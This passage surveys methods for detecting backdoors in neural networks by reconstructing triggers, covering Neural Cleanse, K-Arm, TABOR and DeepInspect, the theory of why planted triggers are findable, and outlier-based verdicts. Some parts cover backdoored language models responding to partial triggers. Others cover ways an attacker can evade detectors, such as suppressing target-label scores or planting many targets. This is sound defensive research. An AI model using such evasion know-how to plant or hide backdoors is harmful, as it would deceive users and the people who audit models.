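Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch in the poisoned models. A network may not learn the exact shape and colour of the square, so a slightly different patch can activate the backdoor more effectively than the attacker's. The penalty on the mask also removes any pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. The mismatch is larger in the Trojan models because the attack retunes particular neurons, which has side effects on others. Many different triggers therefore activate the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest one it can find.

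None of this harms detection, because the defender judges each label by the size of its smallest trigger. The injected trigger is one of the candidates, so if it meets the required success rate, the smallest trigger for the target label can't be larger. Any extra triggers that the attack created by accident can only lower that minimum. In Trojan Square, the injected patch covered 7% of the image, but a change less than a tenth as large could activate the backdoor. This made the backdoor easier to detect, even though the original trigger was harder to reconstruct.

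The recovered trigger is a poor guide to what the attacker would use, though, and it may be only one of several. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in traffic-sign images, each a white square in a different position, all with the same target label. A single run of the search recovered only one of them. Three rounds of searching and retraining brought the attack success rates of all nine below 5%.

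### How long it takes

In the 2019 experiments, searching for a trigger for one label in the YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card. The model has 1,283 labels, so searching all of them took 5.2 hours. The Trojan models have 2,622 labels, larger images and a deeper network. A full analysis of them could take up to 17 days, or more than nine minutes per label. Searching all pairs of labels in YouTube Face would take about 1.6 million runs, or nine months at 14.6 seconds each.

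Wang and colleagues shortened the loop by stopping most searches early. They noticed that the search finds a rough trigger within a few iterations and that the remaining iterations only refine it. After about ten iterations, the list of the 100 labels with the smallest triggers had largely stopped changing. They then completed the search only for those 100 labels and for another 100 picked at random, which they used to estimate the ordinary trigger size in that model. The whole process took 1.3 hours, 75% less than before, and the target label stood out just as clearly.

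Early stopping fails if the target label does not yet rank near the top when the defender discards the low-ranked labels. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found this failure in models from the TrojAI programme. In one model with 14 labels, the trigger for the target label was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so a rule that kept the five labels with the smallest triggers discarded the target label. In samples of 100 backdoored models from each of four TrojAI rounds, the target label ranked first in only 60% to 70% of models after a short initial search, and in about 90% after more searching.

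ABS, another method, has a similar weakness. It stimulates individual neurons, picks out those that push the model towards one label, and uses only those neurons to search for a trigger. In one TrojAI model, the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th, but ABS was following up only the top ten.

### Choosing which label to work on next

K-Arm avoids committing early to one label. Its name comes from the bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each "arm" is a label, or a pair of source and target labels. Shen and colleagues first give every arm two short rounds of optimisation, each of which finds a smaller trigger that still works on at least 99% of the samples. They then work on one arm at a time, choosing the arm with the highest score with probability 0.7 and a random arm otherwise, so that the search can return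 to labels that progressed slowly at first.

Leaving aside a refinement for pairs of labels, the score for a label $l$ is

$$A(l) = \frac{|m_{\text{first}}| - |m_{\text{now}}|}{\text{time spent on } l} + \frac{\beta}{|m_{\text{now}}|}$$

written here so that shrinking counts in a label's favour. The first term is the rate at which the trigger has shrunk, and it matters most at the beginning, when all the triggers are large. The second term takes over later. With $\beta$ set to 100,000, a trigger of size 2,000 earns 50 points from it and one of size 300 earns 333. A clean label often makes quick progress and then gets stuck, at which point its score falls and another label gets the time. The search stops when it has found a small enough trigger or when time runs out.

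Even two short rounds per arm take a lot of computation when there are thousands of arms, so Shen and colleagues first remove the unpromising arms. A backdoored model has learned to associate the target label with images of many other classes, and tends to give that label a fairly high score even on clean images. For triggers that work on every class, they therefore keep only labels that rank in the top quarter of scores on at least 65% of the clean samples. On ImageNet models, which have 1,000 labels, this left about 20.

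K-Arm saves more time when there are more labels to skip. In the first TrojAI round, where models had five labels, it averaged 276 seconds per model against 624 for Neural Cleanse, or 56% less. In the next three rounds, the models had more labels and the search also had to cover pairs of labels. Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000 seconds per model, while the full version of K-Arm took between 204 and 341, about 99% less. The organisers allowed roughly ten minutes per model in most rounds, and Neural Cleanse exceeded the limit in all four rounds.

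Most of the time saved in those later rounds came from removing labels before the search. Without this step, K-Arm took 1,600 to 2,000 seconds. The full version uses some of the saved time to search each promising pair of labels in both directions, because a planted trigger normally works in only one direction, while two classes that look alike are easy to confuse either way. The second search raised accuracy from 75–80% to about 90%.

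An attacker can train a model to evade the filter. When Shen and colleagues trained backdoored models to give the target label low scores on clean images, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 40% at one of the stronger settings. But the models' accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 80% to 65.5%.

The basic loop is still slow on large models. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes, or over 45 minutes per label, and that BARBIE, a newer method that needs no clean images, takes more than five hours for 200 classes. They consider these times too slow for model-sharing websites, which have to check thousands of updated models, and note that one attack can insert a backdoor in 73 milliseconds.

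Their own alternative does not search for a trigger. It computes statistics of the weights in the network's last layer and compares them with those expected from a clean model, which takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. It caught 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored models, with false alarms on 0.95% of clean ones. A defender who uses it learns the likely target label but does not get a trigger to test on images. Reese and colleagues found in TrojAI that weight analysis was fast and did best on smaller models but became much less effective on large, complex ones. They judged trigger inversion more powerful but said it needed more computation.

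### Penalising implausible triggers

Gradient descent produces a candidate trigger for every label, whether or not there is a backdoor. Guo and colleagues ran the original search on a clean traffic-sign classifier and a backdoored one. Many of the false triggers were very large or consisted of scattered specks. Others had a reasonable size and shape but covered the sign itself. For the true target label, the recovered trigger lay on top of the injected one but was bigger.

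TABOR adds a penalty for each of these faults. For large triggers, it penalises the squares of the mask values as well as their sum, along with any colour in the pattern outside the mask. For scattered triggers, it adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values:

$$s(m) = \sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j} - m_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j} - m_{i+1,j})^2$$

Four pixels with mask value 1 have a total size of 4 however they are arranged. Away from the edges of the image, a solid two-by-two block gives $s(m) = 8$, because eight pairs of neighbouring pixels differ in mask value. Four isolated pixels give 16, so the search now favours the block.

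The other two penalties run the model on altered images. To rule out triggers that cover the sign, TABOR blanks out the masked area and adds the loss for the *correct* label. This loss is high if the model can no longer recognise the sign. To trim oversized triggers, TABOR runs the model on the trigger alone, on an empty background, and adds the loss for the target label. This idea comes from methods for explaining a model's decision, which look for the smallest part of an input sufficient to produce that decision.

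These penalties are based on the assumption that attackers use geometric shapes or common symbols in the corner of the image. Guo and colleagues consider only such triggers because, they argue, one in the middle might hide something a person needs to see. The penalties would count against a trigger that an attacker scattered or placed over the main object. The extra terms also slow the search. In the first TrojAI round, Shen and colleagues found that TABOR took 1,142 seconds per model, almost twice as long as Neural Cleanse, and had an accuracy of 80%, compared with 72% for Neural Cleanse.

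### Replacing the mask

In Neural Cleanse, twenty pixels with a mask value of 0.05 add as much to the penalty as one pixel with a value of 1, so a trigger can count as small while faintly changing most of the image. Tao and colleagues found an example when they searched a clean network trained on CIFAR-10 for a trigger that would make it classify aeroplanes as dogs. The trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them slightly, and worked on 66% of test images. The faint changes contributed to this success rate. As the researchers removed the weakest ones, the rate began to fall quickly once about 150 pixels were left.

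They blame this on having to optimise the mask and pattern together. Multiplying one by the other creates many local minima, where no small step improves the trigger although a much better one exists elsewhere. Their version drops the mask and optimises the change to each pixel directly, using two variables, $b_p$ for brightening and $b_n$ for darkening:

$$x' = \text{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(b_p) + 1\big) \cdot 255 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(b_n) + 1\big) \cdot 255\Big)$$

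Clipping keeps the result between 0 and 255. Each of the two terms ranges from no change to the maximum change, and because $\tanh$ rises from $-1$ to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, the search can settle at either extreme. If a single $\tanh$ covered both brightening and darkening, zero change would fall in the middle, where the curve is steepest, and pixels would rarely stay there. The penalty adds up similar $\tanh$ terms over all the pixels, using the largest value among the three colour channels at each pixel.

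For the aeroplanes and dogs, the new search found a 39-pixel trigger that worked on 83% of test images. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, Neural Cleanse's triggers changed about half of the image's 50,176 pixels and worked 42% of the time on average. The new search's triggers changed between 432 and 822 pixels and worked 62% of the time. Each took about four minutes to find, instead of nine.

All of these are natural triggers, found in models that nobody had tampered with. Finding smaller triggers helps detection only if the target label's trigger shrinks more than the other labels' triggers. On 300 TrojAI models, using the new search inside K-Arm improved its accuracy by 2%, from nearly 90%. That gain is much smaller than you would expect from the pixel counts, although there was not much room for improvement.

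### Searching without clean images

In *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (not the group behind the sunglasses experiment) consider a defender who has no clean samples, perhaps because the training data were private. They first generate substitute images from the model itself, much as the attackers did in the Trojaning Attack. In their timing tests, they made five images per class.

The method also replaces the separate searches for each label with a single generator. This is a second neural network that takes a label and random noise and outputs a change to the image. The defender trains it so that adding the change to a substitute image makes the inspected model choose that label, with a penalty once the change exceeds a set size. One training run covers all the labels. The generator has to reach a success rate of at least 95%, and the defender then compares the sizes of the changes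 across labels, as in Neural Cleanse.

Training a generator takes about the same time however many labels a model has, so it saves time only when there are many. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster than DeepInspect on a model with 10 labels and 1.2 times faster with 43, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster with 1,000 labels and 9.7 times faster with 2,622. DeepInspect was also more accurate in several tests where both methods had to use substitute images. When Chen and colleagues gave both methods real clean images, the two performed about equally well, so DeepInspect's main benefit is that it doesn't need clean images.

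FreeEagle also needs no data, but it doesn't create substitute pictures. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the method splits the network in two and uses only the later part. For each class, it optimises an artificial input to that part to make the class's score as high as possible, then flags a class whose scores are unusual compared with the others. These inputs are intermediate signals, so the defender does not get a patch to look at or stamp onto images.

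### Samples and access

| Method | Clean samples | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The training set, or half of the test set | Weights |
| K-Arm | Fewer than 20 per label | Weights |
| Tao and colleagues' search | 50 to 100 per search | Weights |
| TABOR | Test samples resembling the training data | Output probabilities, according to its designers |
| DeepInspect | None | Output probabilities, according to its designers |
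| FreeEagle | None | Weights |

Half of the PubFig test set was only 325 pictures of 65 people, about five each, but Wang and colleagues still separated all their backdoored models from the clean ones.

When a search uses very few samples, the trigger it finds can fit those particular samples and work less well on others. In ImageNet experiments by Tao and colleagues, each search used 50 images and aimed for a 90% success rate on them, but the triggers from Neural Cleanse worked on only 42% of new images on average. If this overfitting makes the triggers for clean labels look smaller than they should, the target label will stand out less. A defender can check for it by holding back some clean samples and testing each recovered trigger on them.

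The access claims in the TABOR and DeepInspect rows also need care. Guo and colleagues assume that the user sees only the model's output probabilities, but they solve their minimisation problem with Adam, which needs gradients. Chen and colleagues say that access through a web interface is enough, but they train their generator against the inspected model, which usually means passing gradients back through it. Someone without the weights could estimate the gradients by making small changes to an image and measuring how the probabilities change. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing them one at a time would take more than 150,000 queries to estimate one gradient for one image.

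## Why a planted trigger is easy to find

Neural Cleanse finds some trigger for every label, so it exposes a backdoor only if the target label's trigger is smaller than the others and gradient descent can find it. An attacker would want to avoid both conditions, but they hold for most of the backdoors that researchers have tested.

### The shortcut argument

Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as dividing the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. A backdoor creates a shortcut from all the other regions into the target label's region.

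Suppose a classifier looks at a single feature that runs from 0 to 30. It answers A below 10, B between 10 and 20, and C above 20, and the defender has samples at 5, 15 and 25. To make the model answer A for all three by shifting them equally, the defender has to subtract more than 15, because the sample at 25 must cross all of B's region. Making it answer C for all three requires adding more than 15, and no single shift makes it answer B for all three. Now suppose an attacker trains the model to answer A whenever a second feature, which is 0 in every ordinary input, exceeds 1. Increasing that feature by just over 1 now makes the model answer A for any input, while C still requires a shift of more than 15. In the traffic-sign model, the second feature would be something like "white square in the corner".

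The general argument is just as short. Let $\text{ASR}_t(T)$ be the share of clean samples from other classes that a trigger $T$ sends to label $t$, and let $q$ be the success rate that the search requires. The smallest change that forces $t$ has size

$$\delta(\text{all} \to t) = \min\{\,|T| : \text{ASR}_t(T) \geq q\,\}$$

If the attacker's trigger $T_t$ reaches the required success rate, it is one of the triggers in this set. The minimum of a set can't be larger than any of its members, so

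$$\delta(\text{all} \to t) \leq |T_t|$$

This is a complete proof, and it doesn't depend on any facts about neural networks or on how the attacker planted the backdoor. It does require that a mask and pattern can express the trigger, because the search covers only triggers of that form.

The inequality also applies only if the trigger works often enough. The white square on the traffic signs fell just short of the success rate required in the search, so the inequality does not strictly cover that model, although the recovered trigger was still smaller than the square. If a trigger works only on stop signs, the inequality limits only the change needed to make the model classify stop signs as $t$. Even if every class has a small trigger, there may be no small trigger that works on all of them.

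To detect the backdoor, the defender needs a longer chain:

$$\delta(\text{all} \to t) \leq |T_t| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta(\text{all} \to i)$$

Nobody has proved that every clean label needs a much larger change, and Wang and colleagues introduce the claim with the word "intuitively". An attacker keeps the trigger small so that people don't notice it, whereas a patch that forces a clean label has to override the real content of almost every picture. The argument depends on using one patch for all the pictures, since a tiny adversarial change is often enough for a single one.

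The experiments mostly support the claim. In all six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested, the target label's trigger was much smaller than the smallest trigger for any other label. But Reese and colleagues report that natural triggers are common in models trained without protection against adversarial examples, such as those in the second TrojAI round. The 39-pixel patch that made a clean network classify aeroplanes as dogs was a natural trigger. Natural triggers are a bigger problem when the defender searches each pair of classes separately, because a change that works on all classes also works on each one, so $\delta(i \to t)$ is never larger than $\delta(\text{all} \to t)$ and can be much smaller.

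The upper limit is also useful only when $|T_t|$ is small. Reese and colleagues list among the method's limitations its assumption that the trigger is small and consistent across inputs.

### Why gradients lead to the trigger

A small trigger can exist without being findable. For example, a model could give the target label only when the 48 colour values in a 4-by-4 corner patch exactly match a secret combination. The inequality still holds, but the output doesn't change until all 48 values are right, so the gradient gives no direction for the search.

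A one-dimensional curve shows what makes the difference. Let $u$ measure progress from the clean image ($u = 0$) to the full trigger ($u = 1$), and suppose the loss for the target label is

$$L(u) = 6.9\,\Big(1 - e^{-(u-1)^2 / (2w^2)}\Big)$$

This loss is flat at 6.9, its value when the model gives the target label a probability of 0.001, except for a dip to zero at the trigger. The number $w$ sets the width of the dip.

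| | Wide dip ($w = 0.5$) | Narrow dip ($w = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the trigger, $u = 1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Loss slightly off the trigger, $u = 0.8$ | 0.53 | 5.97 |
| Loss at the clean image, $u = 0$ | 5.97 | 6.90 |
| Slope at the clean image | $-3.7$ | $-1.3 \times 10^{-19}$ |

Both dips are equally deep, and the trigger is equally far from the starting point. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent on the wide dip moves from 0 to 0.19, then 0.49, then 0.90. On the narrow dip, it stays where it started. The penalty on the mask makes this worse because it shrinks the trigger at a constant rate, and a slope of $10^{-19}$ is too small to offset that.

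Trained backdoors tend to have wide dips. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI researchers observed that backdoored models often have a low rate of change around inputs carrying the trigger, and gave this as the reason gradient-based inversion works. In the table, this rate corresponds to how much the loss rises between $u = 1$ and $u = 0.8$.

A real search moves through thousands of dimensions, and the slope can be shallow for a long way before it steepens. This may be why the target label stood out only after a longer search in some of the TrojAI models that K-Arm scanned.

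### How much a trigger can vary

The dip is wide when the model also responds to many variants of the trigger. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) planted one 3-by-3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier and then ran the inversion repeatedly from different random starting points. The recovered triggers varied a lot and together formed a continuous set within the space of all 3-by-3 patches. Many had a higher attack success rate than the planted trigger.

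A likely explanation is that the training data contain pictures with the exact trigger and the target label, and ordinary pictures with their correct labels, but no pictures with partial or altered triggers. Training therefore doesn't require the network to distinguish the exact trigger from similar patterns.

This tolerance makes a backdoor easier to detect, because finding any point in the region is enough, but harder to remove, because a repair has to cover the whole region. In tests by Qiao and colleagues, the original triggers succeeded 92.3% to 99.8% of the time before the models were retrained. Retraining with a generator that produced many different triggers from the region reduced the success rates to between 1.2% and 5.9%. Retraining with only one recovered trigger left them between 2.4% and 51.4%.

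The region is wider in some directions than in others. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a small black and grey square always in the same place. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also cut it sharply, but brightening them didn't lower it. The sensitivity to position probably matters less for inversion than you might expect from these figures, because the mask has a value for every pixel and the search doesn't have to slide a patch across the image.

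The same researchers made their backdoors much more tolerant by randomly transforming the poisoned pictures during training. They argue that this helps a trigger work through a camera, where distance and angle change. An attacker who wants to put a sticker on real road signs therefore has good reason to make the region wide.

Backdoors in language models can also respond to only part of a trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to output a fixed sentence whenever the prompt contained a five-token trigger, then tested random subsets of those tokens. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. This sensitivity had no clear relationship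 with model size. The researchers conclude that a scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger to detect a backdoor.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found that alternative trigger words, which they made by splitting words by syllable or character count, also drew harmful answers from two backdoored chat models. Some of their figures contradict their conclusion that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. One backdoor in Llama 2 worked on 66% of prompts with the trigger at the beginning and on 18% with it at the end. *Patronus* (2025), a study of backdoors in pre-trained language models, reports that it also found working triggers the attacker had not intended, possibly because training on several triggers at once had created new combinations.

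This tolerance covers only inputs close to the trigger. Even if a backdoor accepted half the possible range for each of the 48 values in a 4-by-4 colour patch, only one random patch in $2^{48}$, about 280 trillion, would activate it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts, without a prompt, from a language model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one text, a question about a Harry Potter title, was related to the backdoor, and even that would not have activated it. Gradient descent does better than random sampling because the loss starts to fall well before the input reaches the region where the label changes.

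### What makes a backdoor detectable

Tolerance is only one of the properties that affect detection. A more general account compares the task a clean model learns with the task the attacker wants the backdoored model to learn. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) set out this account in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, and Reese and colleagues present a later version from TrojAI.

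A task here is a probability distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. The primary task $\mathcal{D}_P$ gives the probability of each pair in ordinary use. To describe the backdoor task $\mathcal{D}_b$, let $A(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added. The backdoor region $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and $A(\mathcal{B})$ is the set of those inputs with the trigger added to each.

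Tang and colleagues require that a clean model not give $A(x)$ the target label. Otherwise, replacing the whole picture with a photograph of the target class would count as adding a trigger, and every clean model would count as backdoored.

The distance between the two tasks is

$$d(\mathcal{D}_P, \mathcal{D}_b) = \sup_h \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_b}[h(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_P}[h(x,y)]\big)$$

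where $h$ can be any function that gives each pair a score between 0 and 1. A distance of 0 means that the tasks are identical, and 1 means that they have nothing in common. If someone draws one pair from either distribution with equal chance, the best possible guess about which one it came from is right with probability $(1+d)/2$.

In the idealised version, $\mathcal{D}_b$ is the ordinary distribution with extra weight on inputs carrying the trigger. Four quantities describe how the two distributions differ. $\Pr$ without a subscript means the probability in ordinary use.

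| Symbol | Meaning | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| $\Pr(\mathcal{B})$ | The probability that an ordinary input is one on which the trigger works | A trigger that works on more classes or, according to Reese and colleagues, tolerates more variation |
| $\beta$ | The weight of inputs with the trigger in the backdoor task, relative to the same inputs without it in ordinary use | More poisoned examples, and side effects on inputs that have no trigger |
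| $\kappa = \Pr(\mathcal{B}) / \Pr(A(\mathcal{B}))$ | How much rarer inputs with the trigger are than the originals in ordinary use | A trigger that seldom occurs naturally |
| $\Delta$ | How far the two tasks differ on inputs with the trigger, from 0 to 1 | A trigger that changes the label more reliably |

As long as inputs with the trigger are more common in the backdoor task than in ordinary use, the distance satisfies

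$$d(\mathcal{D}_P, \mathcal{D}_b) \leq \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(\mathcal{B}), \qquad Z = 1 - \Pr(A(\mathcal{B})) + \beta \Pr(\mathcal{B})$$

$Z$ rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When $\Delta = 1$, the two sides are equal. When $\Delta$ is lower, the tasks partly agree on inputs with the trigger, and the distance shrinks. It shrinks more if such inputs are common in ordinary use, which $\kappa$ accounts for.

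For example, if there are ten equally common classes and the trigger never occurs naturally but always works on the nine non-target classes, $\Pr(\mathcal{B})$ is 0.9. Tang and colleagues treat $\beta/(1+\beta)$ as the poisoning rate, so at a rate of 10%, $\beta$ is $1/9$ and the distance is $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09. If the trigger works on only one class, $\Pr(\mathcal{B})$ falls to 0.1 and the distance to about 0.011. An attacker could also shrink the distance by lowering $\beta$, but with too few poisoned examples the model has trouble learning the backdoor and the attack success rate drops.

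Real backdoors also change the model's answers on some inputs that lack the trigger. These side-effect inputs, as Reese and colleagues call them, add to the distance. The Trojaning Attack, which has many unplanned triggers, seems to be an example.

In tests with four image datasets and six detectors, Tang and colleagues found that backdoors were harder to detect when the distance was smaller. This is evidence that the four quantities matter, but the distance describes what the attacker wants the model to do, not the shape of the loss. Two backdoors could have the same distance and still differ in how easily gradient descent finds their triggers.

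### The backdoor as the strongest feature

A third argument starts from the training data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger can look just like an ordinary feature of the data, so a defender always has to assume something about backdoors. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set.

A feature, in their definition, is a function $\phi$ that returns 1 if an input has some property, such as cat ears or a red square, and 0 if it does not. The training examples for which it returns 1 are its support. To measure strength, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with the feature, after training on a dataset that contains exactly $k$ other examples with it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the label attached to the example, which for a poisoned example is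 usually the attacker's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

One more picture of a rare dog breed makes the model much better at recognising that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weaker feature, because another picture containing it makes very little difference.

Now let $\phi_p$ be the trigger and $p$ the number of training examples that contain it. The assumption is that for some fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, some gap $\gamma > 0$, and every other feature $\phi$ that also appears in $p$ examples,

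$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \geq \gamma + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

The case for it is that, in a successful attack, the trigger should do very little with no poisoned examples, so $g_{\phi_p}(0)$ is low, and should work with all $p$ of them, so $g_{\phi_p}(p)$ is high. The strengths from $k = 0$ to $k = p - 1$ add up to $g_{\phi_p}(p) - g_{\phi_p}(0)$, so at least some of them must be large if $p$ is small. This shows that the trigger is a strong feature at some value of $k$, but not that it is stronger than every other feature or that it is strong at $\alpha p$. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and there would be no reason for a defence to pick out the attacker's instead.

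They checked the assumption on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, training 100,000 small networks per setting on random subsets of the data. In seven settings, a random poisoned example had a higher estimated strength than a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, where 5% of the examples were poisoned, the figure was only 60.9%. Each network had trained on half of the data, which included so many poisoned examples that adding more no longer changed the output, presumably because the networks had already learned the backdoor. The measured strength was therefore close to zero even though the attack worked very well. When the networks trained on 30% of the data instead, the figure rose to 99.3%.

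If the assumption holds, and a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example accurately enough, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem over the training set. Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so Khaddaj and colleagues used an approximate search and removed the 10% of examples that scored highest. In one setting, this raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86.6% to 85.1%.

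This guarantee applies to someone who has the training data and enough compute to train thousands of models, so it does not directly apply to a defender who has only the finished model. But it does suggest why the finished model should contain usable evidence. If a network has learned a trigger from a few examples, and the trigger overrides everything else in the picture, the network must respond to it very strongly. Inversion looks for small changes that produce a strong response. However, a feature's strength does not determine how many pixels it covers, so the defender still has to assume separately that the trigger is small.

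Known backdoor attacks tend to have small triggers, wide activating regions and unusually strong features, but a backdoor can work without these properties.

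## How recovered triggers become a verdict

Even a clean model yields a trigger for every label, so a defender needs a rule for deciding when a trigger is suspiciously small. No single size limit would suit every model. For example, the trigger that exposed the PubFig backdoor had a size of 171, which is about a sixth of the area of a traffic-sign picture. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the size of each label's trigger with the sizes of the other labels' triggers in the same model.

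### The outlier test

Let $s_i$ be the size of the trigger recovered for label $i$, and let $\tilde{s}$ be the median of all the sizes. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from $\tilde{s}$, and the anomaly index measures each label's distance in units based on it:

$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i |s_i - \tilde{s}|, \qquad A_i = \frac{|s_i - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

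Wang and colleagues mark a label as a suspected target if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. An unusually large trigger only means that the label is hard to force.

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, estimates the standard deviation.

Suppose a model has ten labels, with trigger sizes of 12, 58, 61, 64, 66, 70, 73, 77, 80 and 85. The median is 68, halfway between 66 and 70. The distances from 68, in order, are 2, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 17 and 56. The MAD is therefore 8, and the unit is $1.4826 \times 8 \approx 11.9$.

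| Trigger size | 12 | 58 | 61 | 64 | 66 | 70 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 68 | 56 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Anomaly index | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Only the first label exceeds 2. It would stand out much less with the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, because its own small size inflates the standard deviation. The mean is 64.6 and the standard deviation is 20.4, so the label would be only 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. The MAD would be 8 whether the label's size was 12 or 1.

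Wang and colleagues say that a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. The 95% is the share of a normal distribution that lies within two standard deviations of the mean, not the probability that the model has a backdoor. About 2.3% of ordinary values fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, and the defender tests every label. If trigger sizes were independent and normally distributed, the rule would flag a clean model with 10 labels 21% of the time, and one with 43 labels 63% of the time. Real trigger sizes don't follow a normal distribution, so the false-alarm rate has to be measured in experiments.

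### Too few labels, or too many targets

The test needs enough clean labels to show what an ordinary trigger size is. With only two labels, of sizes $a$ and $b$, the median is halfway between them. Both distances are then $|a-b|/2$, and so is the MAD:

$$A = \frac{|a-b|/2}{1.4826 \times |a-b|/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67$$

With two labels, the index is 0.67 whether the trigger sizes are 60 and 61 or 5 and 500, so the rule can never flag either label. Two-label classifiers are common, for example in diagnosing a disease or sorting reviews into positive and negative.

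With three labels, the rule can flag a label, but a single gap between sizes can decide the result. For example, sizes of 50, 60 and 61 have a median of 60 and a MAD of 1, so the first label gets an index of 6.7 even though its trigger is nearly as large as the others.

An attacker can cause similar trouble by planting backdoors for many labels. If the sizes 58, 61 and 64 in the ten-label example fell to 14, 16 and 18, the rule would still mark all four attacked labels, with indices between 2.3 and 2.6. If the 66 also fell to 20, half the labels would be targets. The median would drop to 45, the MAD would rise to 30, and no label would have an index above 1.

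Wang and colleagues found limits of this kind when they gave several labels their own triggers. Their automatic rule could handle up to 3 attacked labels out of 10 in the digit recogniser, 8 out of 43 in the traffic-sign model and 375 out of 1,283 in YouTube Face. Beyond those limits the rule failed, but the search still worked. In the traffic-sign model, every attacked label had a smaller trigger than every clean one, and a person looking at the recovered triggers could see that they resembled the planted ones.

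### How well the test did

In the 2019 experiments, all six backdoored models had a label with an anomaly index above 3, while no label in their clean counterparts reached 2. The test therefore classified every model correctly, but it also flagged some clean labels. It flagged 23 clean labels along with the target in the backdoored YouTube Face model, and one along with the target in Trojan Square.

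Wang and colleagues don't consider these extra labels a practical problem. The labels really were easier to force than the rest, which is useful to know, and retraining the model to resist their triggers lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. Their view is reasonable when the model has a backdoor anyway, but less reassuring for a clean model, where a single wrongly marked label is enough for the method to report a backdoor that isn't there.

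A later test found many false alarms. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, trained ten clean models on each of three image datasets and ran Neural Cleanse on each model five times from different random starting points. It correctly judged the models clean in 72% of runs on CIFAR-10, 62% on traffic signs and only 10% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet. They gave it ten clean images per class, whereas Wang and colleagues had used the training set, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Still, with a false-alarm rate of 90% on the TinyImageNet models, a positive verdict on one of them is almost no evidence of a backdoor.

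### Testing every pair of classes

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, changed both the search and the decision rule. They wanted to detect triggers too faint to see, including ones that work on images from only one class. For each source class $s$ and target class $t$, they look for a small perturbation $v$, added to the pixel values, that makes the model classify at least 80% of the clean samples from $s$ as $t$. The search starts from $v = 0$ and follows the gradient only until it reaches 80%, so it needs no separate penalty on the size of $v$.

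A model with $K$ classes has $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs of distinct classes, or 90 for ten classes. For each pair, Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of the perturbation's size, $r_{st} = 1/\|v_{st}\|$, so that a suspiciously small perturbation gives a large number. They then estimate how these numbers would be distributed without a backdoor and assess how unlikely the largest one would be under that distribution.

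They assume that there is at most one target class, so at most $K-1$ of the numbers can come from the backdoor. They set aside the $K-1$ largest and fit a Gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, to the rest. With ten classes, this means fitting to 81 numbers and setting aside 9. Some or all of those 9 may be ordinary, so the fit allows for the fact that somebody has cut off the upper end. Without this correction, the fitted curve would fall away too soon and the largest number would look too surprising. If $G$ is the fitted probability that an ordinary number is below a given value, the probability that the largest of them all would be at least $r_{\max}$ is

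$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

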